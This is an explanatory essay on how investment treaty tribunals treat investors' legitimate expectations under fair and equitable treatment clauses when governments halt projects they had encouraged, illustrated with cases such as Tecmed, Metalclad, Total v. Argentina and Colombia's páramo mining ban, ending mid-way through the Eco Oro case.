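# Legitimate Expectations and Fair and Equitable Treatment When Governments Halt Projects They Encouraged

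## What fair and equitable treatment is and how a claim works

Fair and equitable treatment (FET) is a promise in most investment treaties to treat foreign investors fairly. Foreign owners often invoke it when a government has encouraged a project and then stops it. They argue that the government's conduct created a legitimate expectation, meaning one that the investor reasonably relied on and that a tribunal will protect. The project might be a landfill, a solar farm or a data center. The government might stop it by imposing a ban or moratorium, or by refusing or revoking a permit. The term "regulatory halt" covers all of these actions.

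### Treaties, claimants and tribunals

An investment treaty is an agreement in which two or more states each promise protections to investors from the others. Most are bilateral, but some cover a region, as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did, or an industry, as the Energy Charter Treaty does. The economic case for them is that legal certainty attracts foreign capital, which brings development. Riffel (2025), in *International Investment Law, Rule of Law, and Democracy*, calls the evidence for the second claim inconclusive. Most of these treaties let an investor take the host state, the country where it invested, directly to an international tribunal.

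Some governments now want to avoid investor claims. Riffel recounts that in 2024 the European Union gave notice of its withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty, and Ecuador's voters confirmed in a referendum their opposition to such claims. The Energy Charter Treaty has a twenty-year sunset period, so withdrawal takes time to have its full effect.

Only an investor from another treaty state may claim, so a purely domestic company has no treaty claim, whatever its government promised it. The foreign investor may own the project through local companies. ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), or Tecmed, the case that made legitimate expectations famous, was brought by a Spanish parent company. It held over 99 percent of a Mexican subsidiary, which held over 99 percent of the company that ran the project. In ICSID's *Waste Management, Inc. v. United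 Mexican States*, the tribunal held under NAFTA that a holding company in a third country need not prevent a claim either.

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration center in Washington, administers cases but does not decide them. The parties set up a new tribunal for each dispute, normally with three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the third presides. In Tecmed, the two appointees chose the president with the parties' consent. Mexico's first appointee resigned on the day Mexico raised opinions he had allegedly given in another arbitration, and Mexico named a replacement. The case took just under three years from request to award.

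An investor that wins normally gets money rather than an order to reissue the permit or reopen the site, so the state can usually keep its halt in place if it pays.

Awards do not bind later tribunals, and no higher court settles disagreements between them. Dumberry (2023), in *The cost of inaction*, surveyed 279 awards on FET and found that tribunals interpreted identical phrases differently. Some treaties promise fair treatment and add that it shall be "no less" than international law requires. Of the 22 tribunals that took a position on this wording, eleven read international law as a minimum that the FET promise could exceed, and all eleven found that the state had broken the promise. The other eleven read international law as the maximum as well, and most of those found no breach. General statements about this field therefore describe what most tribunals have done, and a new tribunal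 can decide differently.

Investors tend to plead FET together with expropriation. To prove expropriation, an investor must show that the state took the investment or destroyed so much of its value that the effect was the same. FET concerns how the state behaved, so an investor that still owns a working but less profitable project can win an FET claim.

### Where legitimate expectations came from

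Older FET clauses are often a single sentence and do not mention expectations. Tribunals took the idea from national administrative law, where courts use it to hold officials to their promises. In his separate opinion in Thunderbird v. Mexico (2006), the arbitrator Thomas Wälde pointed to several national systems and to the case law of the two main European courts (*The Legitimate Expectations of the Arbitrators*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2009).

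National systems disagree, though. English law can protect the promised benefit itself, which lawyers call a substantive expectation, but Australian law does not. Ferguson (2025), in *The Limits of the Comparative Public Law Methodology in IIL*, counts this conflict against the whole practice of borrowing from national law. Zeyl, in *Charting the Wrong Course*, asked whether the domestic sources justify tribunals in protecting substantive expectations at all. Riffel thinks some tribunals have gone well beyond the national laws they borrowed from. National courts weigh the expectation against the public interest, and several give far less protection against new legislation than against an official's broken promise.

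The idea took hold in investment law with Tecmed. In February 1996 the Tecmed group won a municipal auction for a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo, in northern Mexico. The previous operator's permit had no end date, but the federal environmental agency, INE, gave Tecmed's local company one that it had to renew every year. The company did not protest. According to *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the site was eight kilometers from the city, while rules that Mexico adopted after the landfill was built required twenty-five. Residents campaigned against the landfill, and another federal agency fined the company for breaching its permit.

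By the summer of 1998 the company had agreed with federal, state and city authorities to move the landfill, provided it could keep using the old site until the new one was ready. In November, before anyone had settled on a new site, INE refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close.

In its ICSID award, the tribunal found both an expropriation and a breach of FET. On FET, it relied on a joint declaration by the authorities that had tied the closing of the old landfill to the opening of the new one. The INE official who signed the refusal also testified that she knew the company expected to keep operating until the move. INE raised the permit breaches with the company only six days before the permit expired, too late to cure them. The tribunal also concluded that INE's stated reasons concealed the real one, political pressure over the location. It held Mexico liable even though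 it found no evidence that the refusal broke Mexican law.

The tribunal went further on expropriation. IISD notes that it inferred from the price Tecmed had paid that the company legitimately expected to run the landfill for its entire useful life, despite the one-year permit. This inference is hard to defend, because it would let a buyer establish an expectation of operating beyond the permit's term by overpaying.

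The tribunal was much more cautious about compensation. Tecmed claimed $52 million, which its expert calculated by forecasting future profits. Less than three years earlier, the site had cost about $4 million. The tribunal refused to use such forecasts for a business with little more than two years of history. According to the ICSID award, it took the purchase price and added $439,000 for later investment and about $1.09 million for two further years of profit. Those figures add up to $5,553,017.12, but the order at the end of the award is for $5,533,017.12, with compound interest at 6 percent. Tecmed had asked for new permits only as a fallback and had called that remedy "absolutely impossible", so the tribunal did not consider it. Once Mexico had paid, Tecmed had to hand over the landfill.

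### The broad formula and the retreat from it

Lawyers remember Tecmed mainly for one paragraph, in which the tribunal described in general terms what a foreign investor expects of the host state. The state should act consistently, "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", so that the investor may know beforehand "any and all rules and regulations that will govern its investments". It should not arbitrarily revoke permits on which the investor relied. The tribunal held that FET requires treatment that does not affect the "basic expectations" behind the decision to invest.

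Read literally, this passage would make almost any change of policy a breach. *Legitimate Expectations in Investment Arbitration* (2018), a survey by the law firm Aceris Law, collects the objections. The passage was obiter, since the tribunal did not need it to decide the case. The legal scholar Zachary Douglas, who thought Mexico had rightly lost, called it a description of "perfect public regulation in a perfect world" and complained that later tribunals cited it as the definitive authority although it rested on no authority itself. In 2007 a committee reviewing the award in MTD v. Chile treated expectations as relevant to whether a state has breached the treaty, but not as a separate source of obligations.

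Douglas seems right about the facts. Mexico would have lost under a much narrower rule, because its officials had reached an understanding with a specific company and then ignored that understanding when they closed the site.

Later practice has moved toward that narrower rule. Dumberry counted more than twenty awards from roughly the five years before November 2023 that defined legitimate expectations narrowly under FET clauses that do not refer to international law. Tribunals found a breach in only about 30 percent of them.

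### Two kinds of clause

How much an expectation helps the investor depends on which kind of FET clause the treaty contains. An autonomous FET clause promises fair and equitable treatment without tying it to any other standard. Other clauses limit FET to the minimum standard of treatment that foreigners are owed under customary international law, which develops from states' general practice. According to an OECD count that Dumberry cites, almost 80 percent of FET provisions in treaties concluded between 1959 and 2023 do not refer to international law. About 200 treaties, under 10 percent, expressly link FET to the minimum standard.

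Wording between the two is common and gives states little protection. The treaty in Tecmed promised fair treatment "according to International Law", but the tribunal still interpreted that promise autonomously.

The usual statement of the minimum standard comes from Waste Management v. Mexico, decided in April 2004. A Mexican subsidiary of the American company Waste Management had the exclusive right to collect rubbish and clean streets in Acapulco's beachfront tourist district (Bjorklund, 2004, *NAFTA Chapter Eleven*). The concession was for fifteen years, but the business failed amid Mexico's financial crisis of the mid-1990s, and the company blamed the city, the state of Guerrero and a federal development bank.

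NAFTA's three governments had by then issued a formal interpretation confining its FET clause to the minimum standard. The tribunal drew on four earlier NAFTA awards to define that standard. According to the ICSID award, a state breaches it by harmful conduct that is "arbitrary, grossly unfair, unjust or idiosyncratic", by discrimination that exposes the investor to sectional or racial prejudice, or by a lack of due process that leads to an outcome offending judicial propriety. A complete lack of transparency and candor in an administrative process could count as such a lack of due process. The tribunal added that a state's breach of representations on which the claimant reasonably relied is relevant when applying the standard.

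So the broken promise is evidence of gross unfairness, but not a breach in itself. Waste Management lost on every claim. It had sought $36.6 million, according to *Waste Management v. Mexico (II)*, the case record kept by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

In Dumberry's survey, investors won 63 of 120 FET claims under clauses that do not refer to international law, excluding claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, and 6 of 27 under NAFTA. Wording cannot fully explain this gap, because in ten cases under other treaties with clauses like NAFTA's, most tribunals applied the same demanding threshold and still found a breach. The strength of the facts must explain some of the gap, but ten cases are too few to show how much.

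### No general rule outside the treaties

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has considered whether legitimate expectations bind states even without an FET clause. Bolivia, which has no coast, asked the court to declare that Chile must negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. Bolivia relied on a century of statements by Chile that it was willing to talk, and argued, among other things, that these had created legitimate expectations. It pointed out that investment tribunals apply the principle widely. Chile replied that Bolivia was trying to avoid the requirements of estoppel, an older doctrine that holds a state to its representation only if the other state relied on it and, by doing so, either harmed itself or benefited the first state.

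In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (Bolivia v. Chile, 2018), the ICJ noted that arbitral awards refer to legitimate expectations when they apply FET clauses, but held that this does not establish any such principle in general international law. Bolivia lost the case as a whole by twelve votes to three.

The judges declined to derive from investment awards a general rule that protects legitimate expectations, but they did not examine whether one might follow from national laws that protect them, which is the route some scholars prefer. In practice, an investor needs a treaty that covers it and an FET clause that leaves room for a claim based on legitimate expectations. Some recent treaties expressly restrict such claims.

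### Five questions

According to Aceris Law, the tribunal in Antaris v. Czech Republic (2018) required an investor to prove that the state made a clear representation, explicit or implicit, to induce the investment, that the investor reasonably relied on it, and that the state later repudiated it. Separating reliance from its reasonableness, and adding whether the state was justified, gives five questions, and a claim must succeed on all of them.

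1. Did the state give an assurance? Silence is not one. Poon, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Equitable Treatment*, describe a claim against Norway by a Latvian company that caught snow crab in the Barents Sea. Norway had not regulated the catch in its sector before it banned it. The tribunal held that the earlier absence of rules promised nothing about the future.

2. Did the investor rely on it? Encouragement that comes after the money has gone in cannot have prompted the investment. The snow crab company cited the friendly conduct of a local mayor and visiting politicians, and failed partly on timing. Later assurances can still matter if the investor carries on because of them, as Tecmed's company did under the relocation agreement.

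3. Was the reliance reasonable? A tribunal hearing a solar power claim against Bulgaria asked whether the investor actually held the expectation and whether a normal investor would have held it too. Tribunals usually judge this as of the date of investment. A Spanish company that bought into Argentine power plants in 2003, after the country's economic crisis, could not reasonably count on a return to the rules of the 1990s, according to the majority in a case that Poon and colleagues also report. The dissenting arbitrator thought it could, because the government had repeatedly called its emergency measures transitory.

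4. Did the state defeat it? Closing a landfill before the agreed move plainly did. A temporary pause, or a subsidy cut that leaves the project profitable, gives the state more to argue with.

5. Was the state nonetheless entitled to act? Tribunals have not settled whether defeating a legitimate expectation is enough for a breach or whether the state must also have acted arbitrarily, Riffel observes. A serious public danger would help the state on either view. Mexico could not show one in Tecmed, where its own authorities had accepted that the company's permit breaches did not compromise public health or the environment.

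## Which assurances count, and what the investor must have known

Governments encourage investors with contracts, letters, permits, subsidies and speeches. Tribunals give these very different weight, and no treaty ranks them. The closest thing to a general test comes from the 2010 ICSID decision in Total v. Argentina, a claim by a French energy company that owned part of an Argentine gas pipeline business. The tribunal considered the form and content of the undertaking, how clearly the authorities had shown that they meant to bind themselves, and how specifically they had addressed the investor. It thought a claim more credible where the state had solicited or induced the investment.

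For six common sources of an expectation, those considerations give roughly this order, from strongest to weakest:

| Source | Precision | The official's authority | Intent to induce investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization clause | Which legal changes does it cover, and for how long? | Could the signatory bind the body that later changed the law? | Usually plain from the clause |
| Contract | Does any term deal with the change that hurt the investor? | Did the public body that signed control the rules in question? | Clear toward the party that signed, less so toward a later buyer |
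| Written assurance to a named investor | Does it answer the question that matters, about the project as it really is? | Does that office decide the matter? | Did officials write before the investor spent the money, and to secure it? |
| Permit | Which activity, site and period does it cover? | Which other authorities still have to agree? | Weak unless officials also courted the project |
| Incentive law | Does it fix a benefit for a set period, or only state today's rules? | The legislature can grant the benefit but can also amend the law | Often the law's stated purpose, but aimed at everyone |
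| Policy paper or speech | Does it contain any definite terms? | Can the speaker commit the body that decides? | Encouragement is common, an intention to be bound is rare |

This order is only a tendency, since a statute that fixes a price for twenty years can be a stronger assurance than a minister's letter welcoming a project. *Legitimate Expectations and Fair-and-Equitable-Treatment under the Energy Charter Treaty* (2022), a monograph on renewable energy claims, groups assurances similarly, into contracts, individual declarations and administrative acts, informal or general acts, and the legal framework.

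A state cannot escape liability just by showing that its official lacked the power to make a promise. Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs at every level, even when they exceed their powers. The official's authority still matters because an investor who relies on an official with no say over the matter is probably not relying reasonably.

### Stabilization clauses and contracts

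In a stabilization clause, which may be part of a contract or a law, the state promises either to exempt an investment from later legal changes or to compensate the investor for them. The Total tribunal treated contracts, concessions and stabilization clauses as clear cases, in which the investor may rely on the promise as a matter of law.

However, the state must have made the promise to the investor itself. Total invoked two terms of the pipeline company's license, which barred Argentina from freezing tariffs without compensation and from changing the license's basic rules without the company's consent. The tribunal refused to treat these terms as stabilization clauses agreed with Total, because Argentina had given them to the pipeline company. Total had bought its indirect stake from another foreign shareholder about nine years after the privatization.

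In Parkerings v. Lithuania (2007), the investor had a contract but no stabilization clause. At the end of 1999, a Norwegian company's local subsidiary and its partner signed a contract with the city of Vilnius to build and run a parking system. National lawmakers later changed the rules on parking fees and wheel clamping, which damaged the business plan, and the city ended the contract in 2004. IISD's *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2018) explains that the tribunal protected only expectations that arise from explicit promises, or from implicit assurances that the investor took into account when it invested. Lithuania had given no such promise or assurance that its laws would remain stable. The tribunal added that every business knows that laws change, so an investor must investigate and structure its investment to adapt.

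Lithuania was then moving from its Soviet past toward membership of the European Union, which made new legislation likely. The tribunal observed that the company could have asked for a stabilization clause. Because it invested without one, it bore the change as a business risk. But a parking company may not have the bargaining power to obtain such a clause. A city also cannot promise what the national parliament will do, so a useful clause would have needed the national government's agreement.

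The case also shows why an ordinary contract ranks below a stabilization clause. Zhang (2024), in *Restrictive Interpretation of Investors' Legitimate Expectations in the Fair and Equitable Treatment*, concludes from Parkerings that general contract terms do not by themselves create expectations that international law protects. If they did, every unpaid invoice could become a treaty claim. This is in tension with the Total tribunal's inclusion of contracts among the plain cases. The two can probably be reconciled by looking at how the state broke its promise. A private customer could also pay late, so when a city does, the investor can sue it in the local courts. A treaty claim is much stronger when a government uses its power to legislate or license to escape a specific contractual promise, because a private party could not do that.

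### Assurances to a particular investor

Metalclad v. Mexico is the best-known case of officials telling a company to go ahead. Metalclad, an American company, wanted to build a hazardous-waste landfill in Guadalcazar, in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí. In April 1993 it took an option to buy the Mexican company that held the site and a federal construction permit. Before completing the purchase that September, Metalclad asked whether it also needed a municipal permit. In ICSID's *Metalclad Corporation v. The United Mexican States* (2000), the tribunal found that federal officials had assured the company that it had everything it needed.

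Metalclad built openly, and federal and state officials inspected the site. In October 1994 the municipality ordered it to stop because it had no municipal construction permit. Metalclad said federal officials then advised it to apply for the sake of good relations and told it the municipality would have no basis for refusing. Mexico denied that any federal official had called the permit unnecessary. The company applied, resumed work and finished the landfill in March 1995, but demonstrators blocked the opening. In December, thirteen months after Metalclad applied, the town council refused the permit at a meeting it had not told the company about.

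The tribunal held that Metalclad was entitled to rely on the federal officials. Mexican law gave the federal government control over hazardous waste, so in the tribunal's view the municipality could refuse a permit only for a defect in the physical construction. The municipality had identified none. Mexico's constitutional experts disagreed about the municipality's powers. The tribunal considered the treatment unfair even if Mexico was right that the company needed the permit, because Mexico had no clear rule on whether one was required and no established procedure for applications.

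The municipality had refused the same kind of permit to the Mexican company in 1991 and 1992, before Metalclad bought it, according to IISD's *Metalclad v. Mexico*. The option agreement made payment depend on either a municipal permit or a Mexican judgment that the project did not need one, and Metalclad completed the purchase with neither. Mexico argued that the company therefore knew of the risk. But a buyer that raises a known doubt with the competent national authority has done much of what diligence requires. Metalclad's position is weaker because it seems to have relied on what officials told it, when a more cautious buyer would have wanted the answer in writing.

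In May 2001, the Supreme Court of British Columbia set aside the finding of unfair treatment. Mexico could challenge the award in a Canadian court because the parties had arbitrated in Vancouver. Dodge's *Metalclad Corporation v. Mexico* discusses both the award and the judgment. The court held that the tribunal had exceeded its powers by relying on a duty of transparency that NAFTA's investment chapter does not contain. It left in place a separate finding of expropriation, which concerned a 1997 state decree that turned the area into a reserve for rare cacti, so Mexico still owed most of the roughly $16.7 million award. The case remains a good illustration of reliance on officials, but it is weak authority for the meaning of FET.

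In Thunderbird v. Mexico (2006), the investor lost even though it had a letter from the government. International Thunderbird Gaming, a Canadian company, wrote to Mexico's interior ministry in August 2000 to ask whether it could operate machines it described as video games of skill. The ministry replied that it could not prohibit machines that worked as described and involved no chance or betting. But the machines accepted banknotes, paid out winnings and depended partly on chance. The authorities began closing the company's gaming halls in 2001.

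Accounts of the investor's fault differ. Zhang writes that the company falsely claimed not to offer gambling, knowing that Mexico banned it. Farnelli (2021), in *Recent Trends in Investment Arbitration Concerning Legitimate Expectations*, reports the narrower ground that officials' answers cannot create a legitimate expectation if the investor asked without "a proper disclosure" of the relevant circumstances. The narrower ground is safer to rely on but harsher for investors, because a company can lose the benefit of an official letter by leaving out a relevant fact, even if it did not intend to deceive.

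Thomas Wälde, the dissenting arbitrator, thought that the ministry, as the specialist, should have asked questions or answered more clearly if it had doubts. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the regulator knows the technology better than the applicant does, but less so when only the applicant knows how its machines work.

Letters and emails from officials can also fail to support a legitimate expectation because they address a related but different question. The Latvian crab company that sued Norway produced emails from Norwegian authorities, but Poon and colleagues report that these concerned catches by Norwegian vessels and the landing of crab in Norwegian ports. The company needed an assurance that European Union vessels could harvest crab on Norway's continental shelf, and nothing in the emails suggested that Norway would not restrict such harvesting.

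The tribunal in Glamis Gold v. United States (2009) set the most demanding test of inducement. Glamis, a Canadian company, planned an open-pit gold mine in the California desert, near places sacred to the Quechan people. In late 2002 and 2003, California introduced rules that required companies to refill such pits completely. Glamis said this made the mine worthless and sought $50 million under NAFTA. It argued that it had invested relying on existing mining law and regulators' past practice, which had not required complete refilling.

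The Glamis tribunal held that an investor needs at least a "quasi-contractual relationship" with the state, in which the state has purposely and specifically induced the investment. No official had promised Glamis that it could leave its pits open, and the claim failed. The word "quasi-contractual" suggests an exchange in which the state seeks the investment and offers particular terms, and the investor commits its money because of them. Friendly handling of an application is not enough. The tribunal was applying NAFTA's minimum standard of treatment, so an investor claiming under an autonomous FET clause may need to show less. However, a later tribunal took up the test in Red Eagle's claim against Colombia.

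### Permits

A permit is a stronger basis for an investor's expectations than general law, because it names its holder and comes from an authority with power to grant it, but its scope is usually narrow. In Metalclad, the state government's land-use permit stated that it did not authorize any construction or business activity. The tribunal nonetheless thought that the permit implied political support for the landfill. That support probably would not have been enough without the federal permits and assurances.

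An operator with a one-year permit has little basis for expecting to operate for twenty years unless officials have encouraged it to plan on renewal, as they arguably did in Tecmed through the relocation agreement. Where a project needs several permits, getting the first gives the investor little reason to expect the last, particularly if a different authority decides it.

### General law and the Total decision

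The Total case shows most clearly how a general law differs from a promise. When Argentina privatized its gas network in 1992, it set pipeline tariffs in US dollars and adjusted them every six months in line with American producer prices. These mechanisms were based on a principle in the Gas Law that tariffs should cover an efficient company's reasonable costs and provide a reasonable return. In January 2002, during a financial collapse, Argentina converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar and ended the adjustment for American prices. The peso later settled at about three to the dollar, and Argentina left the tariffs frozen for years.

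The tribunal rejected the claim about dollar tariffs. The tariffs appeared in a decree and a license and were part of the law that pegged the peso to the dollar. Argentina had made firmer promises in its 1992 bidding rules, which provided for immediate adjustment if the exchange rate changed, but Total had not bid. It had neither sought nor received an assurance of its own. The tribunal also considered the emergency. Once Argentina had converted the rest of the economy to pesos, keeping gas tariffs in dollars would have given the pipelines a privilege at consumers' expense.

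The tribunal treated the freeze differently, finding that the Gas Law's principle of cost recovery and the tariff reviews meant to implement it were forward-looking by nature and benefited later investors as well as the original bidders. Argentina had never repealed the principle, and it had promised renegotiation in its emergency legislation. For almost six years it set deadlines and missed them. In 2007 it offered a 15 percent increase if the pipeline company's shareholders suspended and eventually dropped their claims. The tribunal held that Argentina had breached the treaty from July 1, 2002, when its first deadline for renegotiation had passed.

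Total could therefore expect Argentina to respect the basic bargain in its own law, but not to preserve the particular mechanisms it had first used to carry out that bargain. This distinction is sensible but hard to draw in advance, because investors and governments will disagree about which parts of a statute are principle and which are mechanism.

Other tribunals had already drawn the line elsewhere. Enron, BG Group and National Grid had taken part in Argentina's privatizations, and they won by relying on the bidding rules as specific commitments. But Sempra, LG&E and CMS had invested after the first round, as Total did, and their tribunals still held that Argentina should not have changed the dollar tariffs. The Total tribunal attributed part of the difference to the treaties, since the preamble of the American treaty with Argentina refers to a stable framework for investment and the French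 treaty contains no such words. Alvarez, a member of the Total tribunal, dissented on several points in *Opinion individual de Henri Alvarez*.

### Is general law alone ever enough?

Farnelli writes that tribunals have taken two approaches. A few treat legal stability as a duty that FET itself imposes, so the state must pay for any change that significantly impairs the investment's value, even if it made the investor no promise. One of these tribunals objected to the "roller-coaster" effect of continual amendments. Most tribunals instead protect only expectations that rest on commitments addressed directly or indirectly to the investor. *Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations* draws a related distinction between stability, a quality of the legal framework as a whole, and predictability, which has more to do with what investors expect.

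One argument for counting legislation as an assurance is that governments use it to attract investment. A state that wants many solar plants passes a law offering a price to anyone who builds one, rather than writing to each investor, and investors respond by sinking money into equipment they cannot move. *The Scope of Investors Legitimate Expectations under the FET Standard* argues that legitimate expectations should work like estoppel, so a clear commitment, even one in legislation, should bind the state if the state made it to induce investment and the investor reasonably relied on it.

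Poon and colleagues describe ACF Renewable Energy v. Bulgaria, a case about a renewable energy act that promised a set price, full purchase of a plant's output and a fixed period of support. The tribunal held that an investor that had met the act's conditions could rely on all three promises, even without a stabilization clause. In the tribunal's view, a state bears the risk of flaws in the incentive schemes it designs.

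Everyone knows that a law that applies to everyone can normally be amended. The Total tribunal reasoned that states keep their power to adapt their laws when they sign an investment treaty, and that tribunals should be slow to infer a limit on that power that the treaty does not state. It found the same caution about legislation in national legal systems. If general law were enough to create a legitimate expectation that the law would not change, every foreign investor would in effect have a stabilization clause that its domestic competitors lacked, and the clauses that some investors negotiate would add little.

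A few lawyers would go further and reject the prevailing view that fair and equitable treatment protects investors' expectations about the law. Farnelli notes that the arbitrator Pedro Nikken dissented from that view in 2010.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on what the particular law provides for the future. A building code contains only the rules currently in force. The argument for protection is much stronger when a law guarantees a price for twenty years to plants finished by a certain date, because the law covers future years and is meant to get people to act on it now. Even so, tribunals in the Spanish solar cases have disagreed about how much such a law guarantees.

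Policy papers and speeches carry the least weight because they usually contain no terms that a tribunal could enforce. The Total tribunal took guidance from principles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2006 for declarations by one state to others. Under those principles, a declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and in case of doubt a tribunal should read the obligation narrowly. A minister's claim that the country is "open for business" would be far too vague. A speech may still help to show that the state intended to induce investment, if the investor also has a more definite assurance.

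### When the investor committed its money

Tribunals usually judge expectations as of the date of investment, so they must determine that date. This is simple enough for a single purchase, but harder for a large project, where the company may buy land, sign a construction contract, build and then expand over a period of years. Zhang argues that a tribunal should examine expectations again at each phase, including any expansion or restructuring.

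The tribunal treated Total as a protected investor from January 2001, when it completed the purchase of its stake, and held it to what it knew or should have known by then. Total had agreed to the purchase in May 2000. Between those dates, the regulator and the gas companies agreed to suspend the American price adjustment for two years, and a judge then blocked the arrangement for recovering the lost increases afterward.

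Dating an investment by phases can help either side. An investor that had no assurance when it bought a site may obtain one before it builds, and can then claim for the cost of building. A company that began with firm assurances may have none for an expansion it starts after the government announces a review. Metalclad, for example, bought the site on one set of assurances and kept building after the stop-work order on another, which Mexico disputed. In setting compensation, the tribunal excluded costs from 1991 and 1992, before the purchase, and costs from other sites. It did not separate the money spent before the stop-work order from the money spent after it, though a stricter tribunal might have.

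### Diligence and public warnings

In MTD v. Chile (2004), the investor won its claim over the state's conduct but still had to bear some of its losses because it had been careless. MTD, a Malaysian company, planned to build a new town at Pirque, south of Santiago. In 1997 Chile's Foreign Investment Commission approved the investment, and the government signed contracts that identified the project and its location. The zoning plan reserved the land for agriculture, and in 1998 the planning authorities refused to change it.

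Chile pointed out that the contracts left MTD to obtain all other permits. The tribunal still found a breach of FET, because the government had approved a project in a particular place against its own urban planning policy. But it also found that MTD had acted unwisely by relying on the landowner, who profited from the sale, and by paying at the outset a price that assumed it could build. The tribunal deducted the land's remaining value from the loss and halved the balance, leaving about $5.9 million.

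By halving the damages, a tribunal can hold both sides responsible, which it could not do with an all-or-nothing ruling on whether the investor's expectations were legitimate. Farnelli sees the same shift in the renewable energy cases, where tribunals have come to consider the investor's diligence when calculating damages rather than when deciding whether the state is liable. This gives a careless company a better chance of winning something, but a government that knows the company was careless can expect to pay less.

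Public warnings can defeat an investor's expectation. Total's managers regarded the first suspension of the price adjustment as a "favour" to a new president and thought that the later court order had weak legal grounds. The tribunal said that an experienced international investor could not have treated these events as irrelevant. CMS, another foreign shareholder in the same pipeline company, had found them serious enough to start an arbitration. Argentina had also given an earlier warning in 1995, when it offered its remaining shares in the company for sale with a memorandum stating that no one could guarantee the peso's convertibility into dollars and that a large devaluation might harm the company's finances.

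Methanex v. United States (2005) extends the point from particular warnings to what an investor should know about its market. Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE. California banned MTBE after it turned up in drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970 million under NAFTA. The tribunal observed that Methanex had entered a market where federal and state agencies were widely known to monitor chemicals continuously and often restrict them for health or environmental reasons. No one had promised Methanex that California would not do so. The tribunal was rejecting the expropriation claim when it made this observation, but the reasoning also applies readily to expectations under FET. The Glamis tribunal similarly observed that open-pit mining was attracting growing environmental concern in California while the company planned its mine.

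Taken too far, this argument would leave investors in regulated industries with no protection, since someone has always called for tighter rules. A government inquiry or a draft bill that describes the eventual measure should count for much more than general public unease. A specific assurance can also outweigh a general warning, particularly if officials gave it when the investor asked about that risk.

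Poon and colleagues report that the ACF tribunal refused to hold against the investor any fear that Bulgaria might unlawfully take back benefits it had granted, because an investor may expect a state to keep its commitments. The tribunal also thought it unfair to assume that the company had as much information as the government.

### Restructuring after the warning

Some investors respond to a threatened measure by transferring the investment to a company in a country with a suitable treaty. Doing this late is risky, as Philip Morris Asia v. Australia (2015) shows. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the tobacco group transferred its Australian business to Philip Morris Asia in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. Philip Morris Asia gave notice of a claim that June and began arbitration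 in November, on the day parliament passed the law.

The tribunal refused to hear the case. It held that an investor abuses its rights if it restructures to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is already foreseeable, meaning there is a reasonable prospect that the measure behind the claim will go ahead. It found that the government's announcement had made this dispute foreseeable, and that the main and perhaps only purpose of the transfer was to bring a treaty claim. The company had cited tax and other business reasons, but the evidence did not persuade the tribunal that they had driven the decision.

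The tribunal never reached the question of expectations. If it had, the same dates would have weakened a claim based on them, because Philip Morris Asia acquired the business ten months after the announcement. The rule still allows some treaty planning, and a group can normally keep the treaty's protection if it chooses its holding company when it first invests or reorganizes before any specific dispute is foreseeable.

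## Projects halted after permits or official encouragement

The developer of a mine or wind farm usually has to spend heavily before getting its final permit. An exploration license typically keeps rivals off the site and lets the holder drill for samples, but it doesn't settle whether the holder may build a mine. An operator that holds every approval is in a much stronger position, as the owners of Germany's nuclear plants were when the government ordered the plants to close.

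According to an award published by ICSID, Colombia's 1988 mining code let a company obtain an exploration license for a defined area. A small-scale miner could later convert this into a ten-year exploitation license, while a larger project needed a concession contract. Colombia replaced the code in 2001. Under the new code, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, a company has a vested right to mine, which later law may not freely remove, only if it has a mining title, an environmental license and an approved works program.

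A company that has only the title can apply for the other two. That chance has value, since investors pay for titles to unlicensed deposits, but the state has not promised to grant the application. The cases of three Canadian companies show how far a treaty protects such a chance. Colombia banned mining where they held titles, and all three claimed under the free trade agreement between Canada and Colombia, which limits FET to the minimum standard of treatment.

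### A ban without a settled boundary

The ban protects páramos, the high wetlands between the upper edge of the Andean forest and the snow line. Most of the world's páramos are in Colombia, where they store and release much of the country's water. The Santurbán páramo, in the northeast, lies over gold deposits.

On February 9, 2010, Colombia prohibited mining in páramos, except for activities that already had an environmental license. The only boundaries available were imprecise ones in a 2007 atlas by a national research institute. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held the law unconstitutional because the legislature had not consulted indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, and the legislature enacted the ban again that June. In December 2014 the environment ministry issued Resolution 2090, which set a boundary for the Santurbán páramo that was almost the same as the one in the atlas.

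In February 2016 the court struck down the exception for projects with existing licenses. In 2017 it annulled the boundary for lack of public consultation and ordered a new one. The ministry had still not drawn the new boundary when a tribunal decided the second of the three cases in February 2024.

### Eco Oro: breach without damages

Eco Oro obtained its first permit for the Angostura gold and silver deposits in 1994, and in February 2007 it signed a concession contract with the state mining institute. In 2009 it applied for an environmental license for an open-pit mine. According to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard*, after the ban, the authorities told the company in April 2010 to prepare a new impact study that left out the páramo, which the atlas showed covering 54 percent of the concession. Eco Oro abandoned the open pit and began planning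 an underground mine.

Other officials continued to support the project. The mining institute extended the exploration stage several times and designated the mine a project of national interest. In 2013 the authorities suspended Eco Oro's duties under the concession until the ministry drew the boundary. After Resolution 2090 they refused to extend the suspension. In April 2018, after the court had annulled that boundary, they gave the company 30 days to submit a works plan for the mine or risk a fine. Eco Oro gave up the concession in March 2019.

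The tribunal ruled on liability in September 2021, and its three members split differently on each main claim. Juliet Blanch presided. Eco Oro had nominated Horacio Grigera Naón, and Colombia had nominated Philippe Sands.

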